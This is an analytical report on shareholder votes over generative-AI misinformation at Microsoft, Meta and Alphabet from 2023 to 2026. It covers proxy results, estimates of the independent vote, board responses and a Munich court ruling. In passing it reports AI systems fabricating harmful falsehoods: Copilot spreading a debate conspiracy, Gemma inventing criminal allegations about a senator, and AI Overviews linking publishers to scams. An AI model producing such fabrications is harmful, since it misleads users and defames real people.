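The filers had improved their evidence. Arjuna Capital and Open MIC's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), a letter to shareholders dated 30 October, gave five examples and attributed all of them to Microsoft's technology. Copilot, the company's AI assistant, had repeated a false claim that CNN would delay its broadcast of a presidential debate by a minute or two, which fed a conspiracy theory that the network could edit the candidates' performance. Image Creator had produced fake photographs of people tampering with ballots. One study had found that only 54% of Copilot's answers to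 medical questions were scientifically accurate.

Glass Lewis recommended a vote for the proposal, although it normally assumes that directors know the business better than shareholders do and opposed three of the six shareholder proposals at Microsoft that year. It reasoned that a discussion of the "efficacy" of Microsoft's policies would help shareholders see how the company was managing potentially material risks. The filers had made essentially the same case for the third part of their request.

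Natasha Lamb of Arjuna presented the resolution as Proposal 8 on 10 December 2024. According to Microsoft's meeting transcript (2024), she complained that the company's reports were "limited to principles". Keith Dolliver, the corporate secretary, replied that public reports already explained how Microsoft was addressing the risks.

Support fell by two and a half percentage points to 18.67% of the total vote, as Microsoft reported in its Form 8-K. Support held up better for two other proposals repeated from the previous year. It barely changed for one on weapons development and fell about a point and a half for one on data centres in countries with poor human rights records. The transparency report may have satisfied some investors, or the subject may have seemed less urgent five weeks after the US presidential election. These are guesses, since the published results do not include voters'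 reasons.

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held about 20% of Microsoft, or roughly 1.5 billion shares. The proposal received 957 million votes, so the three cannot all have voted their full holdings for it. Glass Lewis recommended the proposal, but this did not bring in enough other votes to make up for their missing support.

### A rival proposal on training data

At the same meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, proposed that Microsoft report on the risks of using other people's data unethically or improperly to train AI. The proposal received 36.19% of the vote.

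The wording can't explain the difference. The text in PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* shows that NLPC also wanted an annual report on risks to the company and the public, Microsoft's steps against those risks and how it measured their effectiveness. Glass Lewis recommended both proposals, so its advice does not explain the difference either.

NLPC, however, pointed to more concrete legal costs than the misinformation filers had. The New York Times had already sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement, and NLPC's Luke Perlot told the meeting that the case could cost Microsoft billions of dollars. In a memo to shareholders, National Legal and Policy Center's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), the group also warned of fines under European privacy law of up to 4% of a company's global revenue, or nearly $10 billion for Microsoft. The misinformation filers had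 mentioned defamation suits, but their larger warning relied on an unsettled question about Section 230.

Politics may also have helped NLPC's proposal, because investors with different views could vote for the same report. NLPC worried about government surveillance, while some European asset managers that backed the proposal wanted better disclosure. Misinformation divides investors more sharply. NLPC complained in its memo that US intelligence agencies had flagged Twitter posts as "misinformation" and recommended their removal.

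None of this proves why investors voted as they did, and many seem to have been unsure about the data proposal, which drew nearly three times as many abstentions as the one on misinformation. Its advantage had also disappeared by December 2025, when a very similar proposal won just over 13%, according to GeekWire. If investors simply cared more about data than about misinformation, support for the data proposal should have lasted longer than a year.

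| Proposal at Microsoft | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misinformation | 21.16% | 18.67% | Not on the ballot |
| AI training data | Not on the ballot | 36.19% | Just over 13% |
| Data centres and human rights | 33.57% | 32.03% | Over 27% |
| AI for oil and gas production | Not on the ballot | 9.71% | 8.75% |

### No third vote in 2025

The filers have not publicly explained why there was no misinformation proposal in December 2025. Microsoft could not have used weak support to exclude one, since 18.67% was above the 15% that Rule 14a-8 requires after two votes. The SEC's retreat from reviewing exclusions probably wasn't the cause either, because its staff announced the policy less than three weeks before the meeting. Microsoft did exclude one proposal on its own authority that autumn, but the law firm BCLP reports that it came from John Chevedden, a frequent filer, and that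 Microsoft considered it late.

Most probably nobody filed a third proposal. Open MIC's campaign summary, as archived in March 2026, listed no Microsoft filing after July 2024. The filers had a reason to hesitate, because under the resubmission rule a third proposal would have needed 25% of the vote to be eligible for resubmission, well above their earlier results. Whether this influenced them is unknown.

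Ekō, at least, had turned to another cause at Microsoft, backing the 2025 proposal on human rights due diligence. That proposal attracted 58 co-filers amid protests over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology. It won more than 26% of the vote, a larger share than the AI misinformation proposal received in 2023 or 2024.

Two other proposals on the 2025 ballot dealt with censorship, one of them in generative AI. PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*, the text of that proposal, objects to Microsoft's ban on AI-generated hate speech. It also describes the World Economic Forum's ranking of misinformation among global risks as part of a push for more censorship. Arjuna and Open MIC had used the same ranking a year earlier to argue that Microsoft was doing too little. Both censorship proposals won less than 1% of the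 vote.

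## Meta and Alphabet: the 2024 and 2026 votes on AI misinformation

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. A proposal that these founders oppose cannot pass, so Open MIC and its partners could only hope for strong support from outside shareholders. In 2024, their AI misinformation proposal won 16.7% of the total vote at Meta and 17.6% at Alphabet, which probably means about half of the outside votes at each company supported it. A related proposal at Alphabet in 2026 received only about half as many votes.

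### The 2024 proposals

Arjuna led the filing at both companies, with Open MIC and Ekō as co-filers. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) lists Arjuna as a co-filer, but Open MIC's *Ahead of This Year's Elections, Shareholders Demand Transparency from Big Tech* calls it the lead filer. Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024) also calls Arjuna the lead filer and adds that it acted for the shareholder Stephen Schewel.

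The filers made the same three-part request as at Microsoft, but adapted their argument because Meta and Alphabet also distribute other people's content to billions of users and sell advertising around it. The Meta text, in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation Risks* (2024), refers to falsehoods "generated through Meta's tools and disseminated across its platforms". In the Alphabet version, the filers added content "amplified" by AI and warned that precise ad targeting could carry disinformation to voters.

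This emphasis covered more of the problem, but the filers' argument about Section 230 did not cover as much, because that law still generally protects a platform when a user posts a fake made with someone else's software.

Six days before Meta's vote, the filers wrote in *A message to META investors* (2024) that the company had approved AI-generated ads in India, its largest market, in breach of its own policy. Christina O'Connell of Ekō said the ads incited violence against non-Hindu voters. This was some of the most serious evidence against Meta, but it showed how badly the company screened ads, not how its own AI tools behave. On Alphabet's own AI, the filers cited a study in which Google's PaLM chat system made things up 27% of the time, the highest rate of any system tested.

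### The boards' replies

Meta's board argued that the company's existing policies were enough. In a passage quoted in Open MIC's *Generative AI & Disinformation*, the board pointed to significant investments in content rules and their enforcement, AI tools, and partnerships. Open MIC thought this avoided the issue, because investors wanted to know whether those investments were working.

Alphabet's board gave a similar but longer answer. It cited the company's AI Principles, tests in which people try to get problematic output from the models, filters that block such output, and a button in the Gemini chatbot for checking an answer against Google Search. Google also required advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content in election ads. The board did not say how often Gemini was wrong or the filters failed.

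Alphabet does publish figures like these on other subjects. In the same proxy statement, it opposed a child safety proposal and mentioned its "violative view rate", an estimate of the share of YouTube views that go to videos breaking its rules. The misinformation filers wanted something similar for generative AI. Such a figure would be harder to produce, because a reviewer has to establish the facts before judging an answer, but Alphabet could have checked a sample.

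Open MIC responded to Alphabet's board with an exempt solicitation, again arguing for more transparency and more active steps against the harms (Open MIC, *Generative AI & Disinformation*, 2024). Open MIC (2024) had also written a guide that April to help sustainable investors explain the risks to technology companies, clients and fellow shareholders. At Meta, ISS recommended that shareholders vote for the proposal.

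### Estimating the independent vote

Neither company publishes its vote results by class of share, so estimates of the independent vote usually assume that insiders cast all their high-vote shares against a proposal. A shareholder proposal asking Meta to publish results by class failed at the same 2024 meeting.

Meta's Form 8-K records 839 million votes for the misinformation proposal and 4,175 million against. It also lists 3,448 million Class B "shares" at the meeting. These must be votes, because adding the Class A shares gives the 5,229 million votes that shareholders cast on the choice of auditor. Subtracting the Class B votes from the votes against leaves 727 million, so 53.6% of the remaining votes supported the proposal.

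That matches the figure in Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. The 56.3% that Open MIC gave in a later press release is wrong. Someone may have swapped two digits or copied a figure for Alphabet.

Alphabet's Form 8-K records 2,223 million votes for and 10,396 million against. Excluding all 8,670 million Class B votes gives independent support of 56.3%. Open MIC reported 45.7%, which is the result of excluding only the shares held by directors and executive officers. The first calculation also excludes about 92 million Class B shares held by others, more than half of them by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

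Removing all Class B votes probably overstates outside support. That method assumes every Class B share voted with the board, but then 99.8% of the other votes at that meeting would have gone to a separate proposal for one vote per share, which is hard to believe. Some Class B holders probably abstained, stayed away or voted against management. Open MIC's narrower method treats Schmidt as an independent shareholder, so it understates support among ordinary investors if Schmidt sided with the board. The best guess is that around half of the outside votes at Alphabet supported the AI misinformation proposal.

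Even the lower estimate is more than double the 21% that the proposal won at Microsoft six months earlier. Meta and Alphabet do more than Microsoft to spread false content, which may explain part of the gap. Frustration with the founders' control may also contribute. Five shareholder proposals at Meta won majorities among independent shareholders that day, and the one on AI misinformation had the narrowest.

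### A different request in 2026

Vancity filed the next proposal at Alphabet with support from Open MIC, which announced it in *AI and Misinformation* (2026). The proposal asked for a third-party assessment rather than an annual risk report. The board would commission the assessment, which would cover further steps Alphabet could take against false information "on the platform", and give shareholders a summary.

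An outside assessor is more credible than a company assessing itself, and a single review is easier for a company to accept than a yearly one. But Vancity dropped the explicit request to measure whether the safeguards worked, the strongest part of the earlier proposals. It also let the board choose the assessor and set the detailed scope, although a loosely defined assessment at Microsoft had already disappointed investors.

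The legal risk was more concrete by then. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) includes the full proposal, which cites lawsuits in Delaware, Minnesota, Washington DC and Brazil over harm from falsehoods that Google's AI produced. The Washington suit is a poor example because Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, mainly complained that Google used its journalism in AI summaries without consent and reduced its readership. Vancity had a better example in Gemma, a model that Google removed from its AI Studio platform in October 2025 after a US senator said it had invented "serious criminal allegations" about her.

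### Where the 17% comes from

The proposal stated that Gemini "spreads false claims" nearly 17% of the time. That figure comes from a one-year audit by NewsGuard. Open MIC had previously praised the company's tests of Microsoft Designer. NewsGuard found that AI models in general spread falsehoods in the news 35% of the time, about twice Gemini's rate.

NewsGuard usually takes ten false claims already circulating online and puts each one to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. These prompts are not a sample of ordinary questions. Five failures out of thirty prompts is a rate of 16.7%, and one more failure would have raised it to 20%.

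This is a reasonable stress test, and running it again can show whether a chatbot repeats known falsehoods less often. It does not measure how often people get false answers in everyday use, because most users are not asking about hoaxes or trying to write propaganda.

Open MIC nevertheless applied the figure to AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. It wrote in *Google's AI Misinformation Risk* that these are "used daily by billions of people" and spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. NewsGuard tested the Gemini chatbot, not AI Overviews. Both use Gemini models, but AI Overviews respond to search queries and draw on search results, so their error rate could be higher or lower. The audit therefore doesn't support Open MIC's claim about everyday searches. The claim of billions of daily users also differs from the proposal, which gives a figure of two billion a month.

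The proposal also quoted NewsGuard's finding that Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, advanced false claims 100% of the time "when prompted to do so". This is stronger evidence of a missing safeguard, because NewsGuard was testing whether the tool would refuse. Investors still can't tell from it how many users make such requests.

### Alphabet's answer and the Munich ruling

Alphabet's board again opposed the proposal and gave more detail than in 2024. It said its specialist testing team had completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images and video. It described SynthID, which puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated content, and the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of tests of factual accuracy published in November 2025. It also named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside evaluators that Alphabet works with.

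The FACTS tests are the closest Alphabet came to what the 2024 filers had wanted, but the board's reply gave no scores and did not report how many of the testing exercises exposed a problem. The board also did not say whether any of the three evaluators had looked at false answers in search, so their involvement is weak evidence that a third-party assessment was unnecessary.

Around the time of the annual meeting, a regional court in Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers through AI Overviews. According to Open MIC's account, which relies on published reports, the summaries had associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps. Google's AI had confused them with other companies and made connections that were not in any of the sources it linked to. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, "in its own words", rather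 than as search results.

Google replied that AI Overviews reflect information already on the web and that "the overwhelming majority" are accurate. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the court's finding about the sources. The second may well be true, but with two billion users, even a tiny error rate produces many false statements.

The ruling supports the filers' long-standing argument that a company is responsible for what its AI writes. But it applies German law, so it does not settle how US courts will interpret Section 230. It was also a temporary order about two companies, and it was not yet final when Google responded.

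### Support fell by half

Alphabet's shareholders voted on the proposal on 5 June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that takes its totals from the company's Form 8-K, reports 1,146 million votes for and 11,180 million against. Votes in favor were 9.3% of the total, the same figure as in PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*.

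If holders cast all 8,358 million Class B votes against the proposal, the remaining votes were 1,146 million for and 2,822 million against, or 28.9% in favour. Open MIC reports the same percentage and says that it excludes "the founders' supervoting shares". The figure excludes all Class B shares, including those held by others, so comparing it with the 45.7% that Open MIC published for 2024 understates the decline.

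| AI misinformation at Alphabet | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 2,223 million | 1,146 million |
| Total vote | 17.6% | 9.3% |
| Independent vote, all Class B shares removed | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| Independent vote, directors' and officers' shares removed | 45.7% | 24.8% |

The number of votes in favour fell by 48%, a figure that requires no assumptions about insiders. Open MIC says many boards and institutions treat support above 20% as a reason to talk to investors. The 2026 vote passed that mark on either measure of independent support, but Alphabet's board could also see that the pressure was easing.

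### Other AI proposals

Alphabet publishes only vote totals, so the reasons for the decline are uncertain. PRI lists three investors that announced their votes in advance, all in support of the proposal. One of them, Anima, said an outside assessment would help shareholders judge whether current measures worked.

Results on other proposals narrow the possibilities. The percentages below are shares of the total vote.

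| Proposal at Alphabet | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI misinformation | 17.6% | 9.3% |
| Board oversight of AI | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Human rights and AI-driven ad targeting | 18.6% | Not on the ballot |
| AI training data | Not on the ballot | 12.3% |
| One vote per share | About 31% | About 31% |

Support for board oversight of AI also halved, while support for equal voting rights barely changed. Outside shareholders were evidently no more content with the founders' control than before, but they had lost interest in at least two AI proposals. The change in Vancity's request can't explain the drop in support for the oversight proposal.

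Three explanations are plausible, but none is documented. Alphabet's fuller disclosures may have persuaded some investors. The 2024 filers had based much of their case on that year's elections, while the 2026 proposal did not mention elections, even though the US midterms were due that November. The proxy statement also did not name Arjuna or Ekō alongside Vancity.

Investors had not turned against AI proposals in general. NLPC's request for a report on training data won just over 12% of the total vote at Alphabet in both 2025 and 2026. Excluding all Class B votes, it won about 38% in 2026, well ahead of the misinformation proposal. NLPC had a similar lead at Microsoft in 2024, when it could cite more concrete lawsuits. By 2026, supporters of the misinformation proposal could cite lawsuits too, but it still won less support, so the existence of lawsuits alone doesn't explain the gap.

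The 2024 results at Meta and Alphabet look unusually high compared with those at other companies. At Apple, where shares carry equal votes, a proposal on AI and workers won 37.5% in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that the SEC had refused to let Apple keep it off the ballot. Meta's shareholders gave slightly less support to a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising, which won 14.5% of the total vote at the same meeting as the misinformation proposal.

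### Whether the proposal can return

Under the refiling thresholds, Alphabet could exclude a similar proposal for about three years if the 2024 and 2026 proposals dealt with substantially the same subject. In that case, Alphabet has held two votes on the subject in five years, and the 2026 proposal needed 15% support but received 9.3%. If only the 2026 vote counts, the proposal needed just 5%, so a similar one could be refiled.

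Alphabet has the better argument. One proposal asked for a risk report and the other for an outside assessment, but both were about false information from generative AI, and the rule depends on the subject of a proposal, not the form of its request. PRI also lists the 2026 proposal under the earlier one's title. Since SEC staff no longer review such disputes, a filer who disagreed would probably have to sue.

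At the 2026 turnout, a proposal would have needed about 47% of the votes outside Class B to reach 15%. The 2024 campaign came close to that level or exceeded it, depending on the estimate. The training data proposal faces the same obstacle. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says the proposal can return in 2027, but it too has now had two votes and won less than 15%.

### What the companies changed

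After the 2024 vote, Meta moved away from what the filers wanted. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Its board had listed partnerships among its defences against misinformation just months earlier.

Alphabet's 2026 reply shows that the company has disclosed more about its testing, but Alphabet does not attribute this to shareholder votes. In 2024 the board told shareholders that the AI Principles listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue. Google gave up that commitment in early 2025 when it removed the list, and the board's 2026 reply cites the principles without mentioning the removal.

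The clearest change in governance was a new Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet's board created in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those from AI "as needed". A lawsuit settlement explains this change much better than any of the votes on AI. Earlier in 2025, Alphabet had agreed to set up a board committee of this kind to settle a suit in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust liability. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the separate proposal on AI oversight moved the company to act, but this is unlikely because Alphabet had called a similar proposal unnecessary in 2024 and outside support for it was weak.
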